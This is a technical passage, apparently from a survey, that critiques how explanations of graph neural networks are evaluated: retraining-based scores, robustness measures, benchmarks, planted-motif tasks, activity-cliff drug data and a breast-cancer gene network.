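A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers whose first removals do the most damage:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0,\,0.1,\,\dots,\,0.8} (1 - t)\,\bigl[\text{GInX}(t + 0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\bigr]$$

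The study used six graph-classification datasets of 1,000 to 14,780 graphs each: three of molecules, one of handwritten digits converted to graphs, and two synthetic. The main results come from a summing network.

On a synthetic dataset whose classes depend on planted grids and houses, the experimenters also removed edges in the worst order, starting with the irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell without further training, although the grids and houses were still there. With further training it stayed level, while removing the planted edges first still caused a sharp drop after the first 10%. This is good evidence that part of the fall without further training occurred because the altered graphs were unlike those the model was trained on.

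Further training also changed how the explainers ranked. When the experimenters weighted the ten highest-ranked edges by their importance scores and set all other edge weights to zero, Grad-CAM and occlusion best preserved the original predictions on four of the six datasets. After further training, with 10% to 30% of the edges removed, occlusion and the gradient-based methods had the lowest GInX scores on every dataset except Benzene, where the task is to detect benzene rings. Their ordering of edges was also poor, as measured by EdgeRank. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer scored higher, as did GSAT and D4Explainer, two methods that learn to generate explanations from the whole dataset.

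Even these better methods only matched random removal. Removing random edges did more damage than removing those chosen by occlusion, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, PGExplainer or RCExplainer, another method trained across graphs. But, again except on Benzene, random removal also did about as much damage as removing the reference explanation itself, so even a good explainer had little room to score better than random. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by mutagenicity, randomly removing half of the edges lowered the model's accuracy only from about 91% to about 85%.

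The contrast with fidelity is also less clear than it looks, because setting an edge's weight to zero did not block its message in these networks. The summing network adds a transformed weight to the neighbour's vector, so the vector still gets through. When the experimenters deleted edges outright, the three best methods on the fidelity test changed on every dataset except Benzene.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

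Fidelity measures how much a fixed model's output changes when part of the input is removed, while the GInX score measures whether a model can still learn the task from what remains. The two can differ even when an explanation is perfect.

Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a dataset contains two particular bonds, no other molecule contains either, and the model relies only on the first. Removing the first bond changes the model's output, so occlusion and fidelity+ both identify it. But if the model is trained further without that bond, it can learn to use the second and recover its accuracy, so the correct explanation appears uninformative. An explanation that includes both bonds gets a high GInX score, although the original model never used the second. *GInX-Eval* acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the correlated edges are removed.

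The main objection is therefore that retraining produces a different model. Continuing from the original weights, as *GInX-Eval* does, makes the new model more like the original but does not stop it from learning other patterns. The worst-order control shows why some adaptation is useful, but not that the adapted model still works like the original. The results support the narrower conclusion that the information in the edges occlusion ranks highest is often easy to replace.

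Retraining can also penalise a precise explainer because the way it removes parts of the graph may reveal the class. If an explainer cuts open the benzene ring in every molecule that has one and removes scattered bonds from the others, the retrained model can learn to recognise a cut ring. Random removal leaves no such clue, and it spreads over every copy of a repeated pattern, while an explainer may concentrate on one copy and leave the rest intact.

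### Keeping the explanation and disturbing the rest

Another way to deal with off-distribution graphs is to give them less weight. Fang, Liu and colleagues, in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (2023), keep the model as it is and leave the explanation in place. If the explanation contains what the model needs, changes elsewhere should have little effect. Their measure, OAR, randomly adds and deletes edges outside the explanation and averages the resulting predictions:

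$$\bar{f}(S) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f(G'_k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Each $G'_k$ is an altered graph that still contains $S$. The closer the average is to the original prediction, the better the explanation. The weight $w_k$ comes from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild graphs from the dataset. It rebuilds unfamiliar graphs poorly, and OAR gives those graphs, such as molecules with a broken carbon ring, low weights.

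OAR resembles Zorro's test with random features, except that it changes edges and weights the results. A simpler version, SimOAR, drops the autoencoder and limits the number of edges that can change.

Fang and colleagues tested the measures on six explainers, not including occlusion. They ranked the explainers by recall, the share of the expected edges that an explanation contains, and checked how well each measure reproduced that ranking. They scored agreement as the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that both rankings put in the same order, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

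| Measure | BA3 (synthetic) | TR3 (synthetic) | Handwritten digits | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the explanation | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Filling in the rest with a generative model | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| OAR | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SimOAR | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

OAR agreed best with recall, or tied for best, on all four datasets. This makes OAR a better measure of the model only if the model learned the expected patterns, and Fang and colleagues accept that the model may not have learned them exactly. Training the autoencoder took 93.7% of OAR's total running time on a dataset of 70,000 digits, which is one reason they recommend SimOAR for general use.

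OAR disturbs everything except the nodes or edges in the explanation, so it does not favour occlusion by construction. But like fidelity−, it tests only whether the explanation is sufficient. An explanation that contains the whole graph leaves nothing to disturb and gets a perfect score, so evaluators have to control the explanation's size.

### Whether the measures are interchangeable

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found that measures of faithfulness need not agree. They fitted seven measures, including fidelity+ and fidelity−, into one scheme in which an evaluator chooses how to measure a change in the output and which changes to the graph to allow. They proved that, for some models and graphs, the choice of allowed changes alone can move a score across its whole range.

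Azzolin and colleagues also measured how much the second choice matters in practice, using networks that produce their own explanations. One network, GSAT, scored 78 out of 100 for sufficiency when the test replaced the surroundings of each explanation with those from another graph and also removed random edges. When the test only deleted random edges from the surroundings, GSAT scored 84 and moved from second place to first among three networks. The top two scores were within the variation between runs, so the change in rank is weaker evidence than the change in GSAT's score. They warn that a bank could exploit this freedom by reporting a high faithfulness score without saying how it altered the graphs.

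Fidelity+ also does not penalise irrelevant edges or nodes in an explanation. Suppose the model in the one-layer example predicts a value only for node A, computed as A + B = 3. Removing the explanation {B} lowers the output by 1, and so does removing {B, C}, although C is outside the receptive field. Azzolin and colleagues propose instead removing a fixed number of elements chosen at random from the explanation. When one element is removed, {B} still scores 1, but {B, C} scores 0.5 on average.

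A randomised form of fidelity+ deletes each edge of the explanation with the same probability. When GSAT's explanations grew from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, this score rose slightly, from 18 to 21. The proposed measure fell from 54 to 34, correctly penalising the unnecessary edges.

They call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. They also prove that, in a network expressive enough to give different neighbourhoods different vectors, the only strictly faithful explanation is the entire receptive field for a node-level prediction and the whole graph for a graph-level one. These explanations are the same whatever the network has learned. A useful explanation therefore has to leave out some small influences, and the evaluator has to decide which are small enough to ignore.

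### The 2026 benchmark of two million explanations

Nerini and colleagues applied eight explainers to ten node-level and edge-level tasks, using two-layer GCNs and attention-based networks. They generated about two million explanations and judged them without reference answers. Their main measure, pertinence, compares the explainer's ranking with random rankings. The evaluator removes edges one at a time in the explainer's order until the prediction changes, up to 100 steps, then repeats the same number of removals in a random order. The score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further:

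$$p = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\bigl[C_{\text{expl}}(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k)\bigr]$$

Here $C(k)$ is the model's output after $k$ removals and $K$ is the number of steps. The final score is an average over many random orders. For features, the evaluator replaces their values with those from a typical example with a different prediction.

Stability measures whether an explainer gives the same answer twice. For two score vectors from the same input, each rescaled to length 1, it is

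$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert$$

and is 1 when they are identical. The table shows results for node classification.

| Explainer | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Edge stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
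| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Gradient times input and integrated gradients also had the highest feature pertinence on the other three types of task. GNNExplainer ranked features well in classification but was close to random on edges in most tasks. Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input as the default because it usually matched integrated gradients and took at most about 0.03 seconds per explanation. They advise against using GraphMask. On average, GNNExplainer took 0.9 to 2.7 seconds per explanation and GraphMask took 3.4 to 12.4 seconds.

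The measure counts ties as failures, so every explainer's score falls if many removals have no effect. A ranking can therefore score below 0.5 without being worse than random.

Nerini and colleagues attribute the weakness of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to a lack of access to the model's internals, but this cannot be the full reason, because GNNExplainer uses the model's gradients to learn its mask. A more likely reason is that its edge weights mainly reflect whether an edge supports the prediction, as He and colleagues found, and not how strongly. Pertinence depends on the exact order of the edges, and a mask designed to identify a sufficient group of edges can do that well and still rank them badly. Gradient times input, by contrast, approximates the effect of removing each element, which is close to what the test measures.

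The benchmark did not include occlusion. Nerini and colleagues required explainers to handle classification and regression on both nodes and edges, score features as well as edges, and have an open-source licence. These criteria also excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX. Part of occlusion's result can still be predicted. If it ranked edges by how much the output fell after removing each one, no random order could do better at the first step, but from the second step on, its score would depend on how the edges interact. With a fixed masking value, its stability would be 1.00, as would the stability of an explainer that gave every graph the same arbitrary scores.

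### Scoring explanations by generalisation

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose judging an explainer by whether its explanations help a new model. They reason that a true cause should keep its predictive value when other properties of the data change. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide a dataset into four ranges of some property, such as molecular weight, and train an ordinary network on one range.
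2. Explain its predictions and find the connected subgraph that the explainer marks most often.
3. Train a new network on the same range, with a penalty on its gradients at nodes outside every copy of that subgraph.
4. Test both networks on the other ranges.

The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage gain in balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

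A rise from 0.80 to 0.84 gives a score of 5%.

Scoring an explanation by how well it helps a new network generalise tests what determines the label rather than how the original model works. If the original model relies on an artefact of the training data, a correct explanation highlights that artefact, and guiding a new network towards it should hurt generalisation. A low score can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that it accurately describes a bad model.

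Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 networks on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. They compared five gradient-based explainers, GNNExplainer, GraphMask and PGExplainer, but did not include occlusion. In their main results, guidance from the reference explanations improved attention-based networks by 0.01% to 10.58%. But on one molecular dataset it made a summing network worse in two of the four ranges, so even a reference explanation can get a negative score.

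On the mutagenicity data, split into four ranges of molecular weight, most explainers scored above zero but well below the reference explanations. Gradient times input scored below zero in two of the ranges, although it did well in Nerini and colleagues' benchmark.

On synthetic graphs containing triangles, most explainers scored exactly zero. The subgraph they marked most often was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. Every node therefore counted as important, so the penalty had no effect and the new network trained exactly like the ordinary one. The zeros result from reducing many explanations to one common subgraph, so they do not show whether the original node scores were right.

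The small positive scores may also be a result of selection. For each training range, Zhang and colleagues report the best result among the other three ranges, and the best of three noisy results tends to be positive even if guidance has no effect on average.

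## Testing explanations against planted causes and laboratory data

Fidelity compares an explanation with the model's own output. Researchers can also compare an explanation with a known answer, either a pattern they planted in synthetic graphs or the effect of a change measured in a laboratory. According to Tortorella (2025), evaluations of graph explainers typically start from a dataset annotated with the correct explanations. Unlike fidelity+, this kind of test doesn't remove anything from the graph, so it doesn't repeat the subtraction that occlusion uses. But the known answer describes the data, and the model may have learned something else.

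### Why a model may not use the planted motif

In the usual synthetic test, the experimenter generates a random graph, attaches a small motif such as a house and derives the labels from the motif. An explainer scores well if it highlights the motif. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) objected to this procedure in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. As summarised in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023), their objections mostly concern what the network has learned.

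Each graph in BA-2Motifs contains either a house or a five-node cycle, so a network could learn to detect houses and predict "cycle" by default when it finds none. Its prediction for a cycle graph then comes from a bias term, and masking a node of the cycle has no effect. Occlusion correctly gives every node in the cycle a score of zero, but these scores count as a failure when compared with the planted motif.

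A network can also rely on only part of a motif. The extra edge in a house creates a triangle, so if the rest of the graph has no triangles, three of the five house nodes are enough to identify the class. If the network uses only those three, an explanation that marks just them covers 60% of the planted nodes, while one that marks all five gets a perfect score despite including two nodes the network didn't use.

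If a motif surrounds the target node, an explainer can find it without using the model, by marking the target's nearest neighbours or the nodes that random walks from the target visit most often. Chaszczewicz reports that in *GraphFramEx*, simple baselines of this kind almost always beat more sophisticated explainers on the original synthetic datasets.

Finally, the network may predict poorly, or its architecture may make it use nodes outside the motif. In a GCN, for example, the number of neighbours affects every message, so edges between the motif and the rest of the graph influence the output even if the classifier is perfect.

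Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built DT+GNN, a network whose rules people can read. Each node is in one of a few states, which small decision trees update. A tree might check whether a node has more neighbours in one state than in another. When they trained the model to distinguish enzymes from other proteins, it counted how often certain structures occurred and ignored how they were connected. A researcher who expected a connected motif would have marked a correct explanation of this model as wrong. The trees describe only this model, though, and an ordinary network with the same accuracy might work differently.

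There is also evidence that planted answers can be a reasonable guide. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) used three datasets with reference explanations. Explainers that matched the references better also tended to do better on tests of whether the highlighted part was necessary and sufficient for the prediction. This would be expected if the models mostly used the planted patterns. But the correlation compares the explainers' overall results, so it doesn't show that the models used those patterns in every prediction.

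*B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses real molecules and tasks in which the rule behind each label is known, and it found weaknesses in existing explainers. However, a network trained on real molecules can still learn a rule other than the known one that gives the same labels.

### The infection task

Faber and colleagues designed three tasks to avoid these problems: infection, community and negative evidence. In the infection task, a network predicts how far each node is from the nearest infected node. He and colleagues generated a version with 1,000 nodes, 50 of them infected, and directed edges placed at random. The six classes are distances of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and 5 or more. The correct explanation is the shortest path from an infected node to the target.

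No default answer gives the right distance for every node, and marking all of the target's neighbours would include many edges that aren't on the path. If a node has only one shortest path, every edge on it is necessary, because removing any of them increases the distance. Evaluators therefore follow a suggestion by Faber and colleagues and score only the nodes with a unique shortest path, which leaves out most of the graph. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024), 1,057 of 5,000 nodes qualified for a two-layer network and 974 for a three-layer one.

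Suppose the path runs from an infected node S through a healthy node U to the target T, and that the network computes distances correctly on any graph. Deleting either edge on the path increases the distance, while deleting any other edge leaves it at 2, so edge occlusion finds the right path. Node occlusion finds only S, because replacing a node's features with those of a healthy node changes the prediction for S but has no effect on U, which is already healthy. Judged against the whole path, node occlusion looks incomplete, although it has correctly identified the node whose features mattered.

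Masking with zeros is harder to predict, because the features are one-hot and a node with two zeros is neither infected nor healthy.

The restriction to unique shortest paths also helps edge occlusion. If two equally short paths shared no edges, removing any one edge would leave the other path intact, so every edge would score zero.

According to *GraphFramEx*, Faber and colleagues tested saliency, occlusion, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer. Chaszczewicz reports that the two graph-specific explainers did poorly, the gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method, including occlusion, did well on all three tasks. GNNExplainer probably did poorly in part because it cannot mark negative evidence, as described earlier.

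In later benchmarks that followed the same guidelines, no single method was consistently best. Chaszczewicz describes one in which SubgraphX came first on generated graphs but gradient-based methods led on three real datasets. In another, the ranking changed with the dataset and the architecture.

He and colleagues used the infection task to test whether an explainer could recover the route itself. They used gradients to search for the walk through the layers that contributed most to the output. This walk matched the correct path in 99.07% of cases. An earlier method that approximates the walk scores found the correct path in 91.12% of cases, in about the same time. The network made no errors on the test graph, and a search that was given no information about the correct paths would be very unlikely to find nearly all of them by chance. This is good evidence that the network uses the shortest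 path and that the walk scores reflect it.

### Activity cliffs in drug discovery

Drug potency data has no planted causes, but chemists often measure what happens when they change one part of a molecule. An activity cliff is a pair of similar molecules with very different potencies. Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and Weskamp (2022) built a benchmark from such pairs. *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks* (Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna, 2023) used this benchmark to test a new way of training GNNs.

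The two molecules in a pair bind to the same protein and share a core that makes up at least half of their structure. Their potencies, measured as the concentration needed to halve the protein's activity, differ at least tenfold. The benchmark assumes that the parts outside the shared core cause this difference. It began with 723 proteins. The 2023 study ensured that no molecule appeared in both the training and test pairs, then kept the 350 proteins that still had at least 50 training pairs.

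An explainer passes on a pair if it gives the higher average score to the changed part of the more potent molecule:

$$g(i,j) = \mathbb{1}\bigl[\operatorname{sign}(\bar{a}_i - \bar{a}_j) = \operatorname{sign}(y_i - y_j)\bigr]$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average attribution of the atoms of molecule $i$ outside the shared core, and $y_i$ is that molecule's measured potency on a logarithmic scale. The direction score is the share of pairs that pass, so guessing gives about 0.5. An alternative measure checks whether each atom's score has the expected sign, but that sign depends on the partner molecule, because the same group can belong to the more potent molecule in one pair and the less potent one in another.

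Even a correct explanation of a correct prediction can fail the direction test, because the test averages over atoms. Suppose a model adds up atom contributions. In one molecule the changed part has six atoms contributing 0.2 each, and in the other it has one atom contributing 0.5. The totals are 1.2 and 0.5, so the model correctly predicts that the first molecule is more potent. But the averages are 0.2 and 0.5, so the explanation fails the test because it scores the second molecule higher.

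Amara and colleagues compared five explainers on GNNs:

- node masking, which is node occlusion with zeros
- class activation mapping (CAM), which applies the weights of the output layer to each atom's final vector
- Grad-CAM
- gradient times input
- integrated gradients

As a control, random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, were trained on molecular fingerprints. To mask an atom for a random forest, the atom was changed to a type that did not occur in the data, and the fingerprint was recomputed.

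Node masking and CAM scored best among the GNN methods, but atom masking on random forests beat both. Scores stayed fairly level as the shared core grew, then fell for every method once the core made up more than 85% to 90% of the structure. With such a large core, the potency difference has to come from only a few atoms, and the average depends on very few scores.

### What the activity-cliff results say about the models

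Masking did better on random forests than on GNNs, so masking atoms one at a time cannot fully explain the GNNs' lower scores. Both the models and the masking operation differed. Average prediction errors were similar, at 0.35 for random forests and 0.34 for GNNs with standard training, but the average correlation with measured potency was 0.95 for random forests and 0.89 for GNNs. The GNNs' results also varied much more between proteins. For some proteins, the GNN may have learned little correct chemistry for masking to reveal.

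The masking operation could also favour the random forests. Changing an atom to an unknown type removes the known substructures containing it from the fingerprint. Most molecules lack most substructures, so the altered fingerprint may still be fairly similar to those in the training data. Setting all of an atom's features to zero may give a GNN an input much less like its training data. Testing several masking values on the same GNNs would show how much of the gap this difference explains.

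The new training method gives clearer evidence, because it changes the model while keeping the explainers the same. It adds a penalty for each pair of molecules:

$$\mathcal{L}(i,j) = \bigl[(s_i - s_j) - (y_i - y_j)\bigr]^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the output the network would give if its readout averaged only the final vectors of the atoms outside the shared core. The penalty trains the network to attribute the measured difference in potency to the atoms that differ. It raised the direction score for 66% of proteins with CAM and 63% with node masking. In one molecule that blocks a blood-clotting protein, the changed part should have scored positive. Integrated gradients gave that part an average score of −0.27 under standard training and +0.39 with the penalty.

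For CAM, part of the gain follows from the definition of the penalty. If the output layer is linear with weights $w$ and constant $c$, then

$$s_i = c + w \cdot \bar{h}_i = c + \bar{a}_i^{\text{CAM}}$$

where $\bar{h}_i$ is the average final vector of the changed atoms. The constant cancels when two molecules are compared, so $s_i - s_j$ is exactly the difference in average CAM scores. Training therefore optimises the quantity whose sign the benchmark checks. The improvement on test molecules still shows that the network learned something that carries over to new pairs.

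The same penalty made predictions worse, raising the average error from 0.34 to 0.47. A higher direction score doesn't necessarily mean a better model, and here it can't mean a better explainer, because the explainers didn't change.

The GNN's accuracy also limits how well a faithful explainer can score. Suppose a GNN correctly predicts which molecule is more potent in 80% of pairs. An explainer whose scores always agree with the direction of the GNN's prediction will have a direction score of 0.80. An explainer can exceed this only by disagreeing with the GNN on some of the pairs the GNN gets wrong. Replacing the measured potencies in the test with the predicted ones would remove this limit, because the test would then measure agreement with the GNN, but the problem with averages would remain.

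### Planted signals in a gene-network study

Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, combined planted answers with patient data. They compared saliency, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), but not occlusion. Each synthetic graph had 8 to 12 nodes with one feature each, standing for the activity of a gene. They planted four kinds of signal:

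- a single node that determines the class
- a hub and its direct neighbours, with the neighbours changing more than the hub
- a pathway of five connected nodes that change together
- a cascade of five nodes whose signal grows from one end to the other

The networks classified all the test graphs correctly. The table shows the average share of absolute attribution that each explainer gave to the planted nodes, next to the share those nodes would get if all nodes scored equally.

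| Signal | Equal scores | Saliency | Integrated gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single node | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Hub | – | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Higgins and colleagues conclude that saliency is best for single-node signals, and that integrated gradients and LRP are best for signals spread over several nodes. The first conclusion depends on the measure. Saliency ranked the correct node first in every graph, compared with 90% of graphs for GNNExplainer and 70% for integrated gradients and LRP. But it gave that node only 27% of the total attribution, less than half the share that integrated gradients and LRP gave it.

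They also report how often at least one planted node ranked in the top five. This is a very easy test, since a random ranking passes it 97% of the time for a pathway of 5 nodes in a graph of 12.

The results for pathways and cascades may say more about the feature values than about what the networks learned to single out. Suppose a network simply adds up all 12 features. The five planted nodes have values of 2, and the other seven have random values averaging 0.24 in size, as they would with the study's background noise. The total separates the two classes easily, so the network never has to learn where the pathway is. Every derivative is the same, and saliency gives the planted nodes 5/12 of the attribution, or 0.42. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, and gives them

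$$\frac{5 \times 2}{5 \times 2 + 7 \times 0.24} \approx 0.86$$

Occlusion with zeros would give the same 0.86. Both results are faithful, because saliency shows that the network treats all nodes alike, and the 0.86 shows that most of this output comes from the planted nodes. A test that counts only the planted nodes as correct gives higher scores to methods that include the feature's value.

A separate comparison of LRP rules shows how much a weaker network can lower an explainer's score, which could be mistaken for a fault in LRP. The network for the single-node task was only 80% accurate in this comparison. The same LRP rule as before gave the correct node 0.16 of the attribution instead of 0.65 and ranked it first in 27% of graphs instead of 70%.

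### The same explainers on patient data

Higgins and colleagues then trained a network to distinguish breast tumours from normal tissue, using gene activity in 1,222 samples. The nodes were proteins, and the edges were known interactions between them. The network reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. No reference explanation exists for such a model, so they checked whether the attributions concentrated around four genes with known roles in cancer: TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC.

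They used two measures. Enrichment is the average attribution of a gene and its direct neighbours divided by the average elsewhere. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen gene from this neighbourhood outranks one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over the four genes.

| Explainer | Enrichment | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 4.4 to 11.2 | 0.26 to 0.29 |
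| Saliency | 2.0 to 2.8 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| LRP | 0.6 to 2.9 | 0.37 to 0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.36 |

Integrated gradients had the highest enrichment and the lowest AUC. This can happen when a few neighbours have very large scores but most score lower than a typical gene elsewhere. The method therefore found the cancer genes only if a few large scores are enough to count as finding them.

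Integrated gradients also gave all four cancer genes a score of zero. Attribution peaked among their direct neighbours and then declined with distance. Higgins and colleagues suggest that the signal lies in a gene's neighbourhood more than in the gene itself. A simpler explanation could be that the activity data for these genes were missing and had been replaced with zeros. The features would then equal the baseline, and the scores would have to be zero. Saliency, which doesn't multiply by the feature's value, gave high scores to ESR1 and TP53. Checking the input values for the four genes would show which explanation is right.

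The explainers also highlighted genes with very different functions. The top 100 candidates from integrated gradients were weighted towards genes involved in making proteins, those from saliency towards signalling between nerve cells, and those from LRP towards the breakdown of drugs and other foreign substances. Combining the rankings produced a list with more genes for growth-factor and immune signalling, which fits breast cancer better. Higgins and colleagues treat the candidates as hypotheses that need independent validation.

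The better fit doesn't show that the combined list describes the network more accurately. The network only had to separate tumours from normal tissue, and growing tumours may well differ in how much protein they make. If the network used that difference, the list from integrated gradients would be more faithful to the network, though less interesting to a cancer biologist.

### From plausibility to faithfulness

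An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what experts expect, and faithful if it agrees with what the model does. Funke and colleagues argue that it is impossible to collect true explanations of a trained model's decisions. Plausibility is easier to check, so researchers often use it as evidence of faithfulness. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely faithful explanations are to be plausible than unfaithful ones.

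Let $p$ be the probability that the model uses the expected cause, and assume that a faithful explainer highlights the cause exactly when the model uses it. Let $q$ be the probability that an unfaithful explainer highlights it. Seeing the explainer highlight the expected cause then multiplies the odds that it is faithful by $p/q$, and seeing it miss the cause multiplies them by $(1-p)/(1-q)$.

| $p$ | $q$ | After a match | After a mismatch |
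|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | × 9 | × 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | × 1.1 | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | × 5 | × 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | × 0.5 | × 1.75 |

A match and a mismatch with the planted cause are both informative when the model almost certainly uses that cause and a lucky match is unlikely. The infection task comes close to this case. A match is very weak evidence of faithfulness if an unfaithful explainer would usually find the cause too, as when a motif surrounds the target. In the last row, a match is evidence against the explainer, because the model probably relies on something else.

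Neither probability is known for the breast-cancer network. Thousands of genes might separate tumours from normal tissue, so $p$ could be low for any particular gene. And $q$ could be high, because well-studied cancer genes tend to have many recorded interactions and some explainers favour well-connected nodes. The hub scores that Higgins and colleagues derived from integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the number of connections. This isn't necessarily a fault in the explainer, because a well-connected gene has more routes to the output in a network that sums messages.

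Experimenters can estimate $p$ by changing the planted cause while keeping the rest of the graph the same. If replacing a house with a cycle changes the prediction in nearly every test graph, the network responds to a difference between the two shapes, though perhaps only to the house's triangle. Setting the weights by hand, as Matuszek and colleagues did, removes most of the doubt about what the network responds to but provides less evidence about trained networks.

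Researchers can estimate $q$ by running the explainer on a network that has learned nothing useful. Chaszczewicz describes an image experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) in which many saliency methods produced similar, sensible-looking maps for a properly trained network and for one trained on random labels. If an explainer still highlights the nitro groups when a molecular network has been trained on shuffled labels, highlighting them in the real network is weak evidence that the network uses them. Failing this check on one task doesn't prove that a method always ignores the model, because the architecture alone can sometimes produce maps that look like explanations.

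When an explanation disagrees with laboratory data, a chemist needs to check the model's prediction before concluding that the explainer failed. Suppose adding a group made a drug ten times as potent, but node occlusion gives the group a negative score. If the model wrongly predicts that the drug became weaker, the score may accurately explain that prediction. If the model correctly predicts the increase, the group may be redundant with another part of the molecule, or the masking value may be a poor comparison. The chemist can test both possibilities by masking the whole group and by replacing it with the group that was there before.
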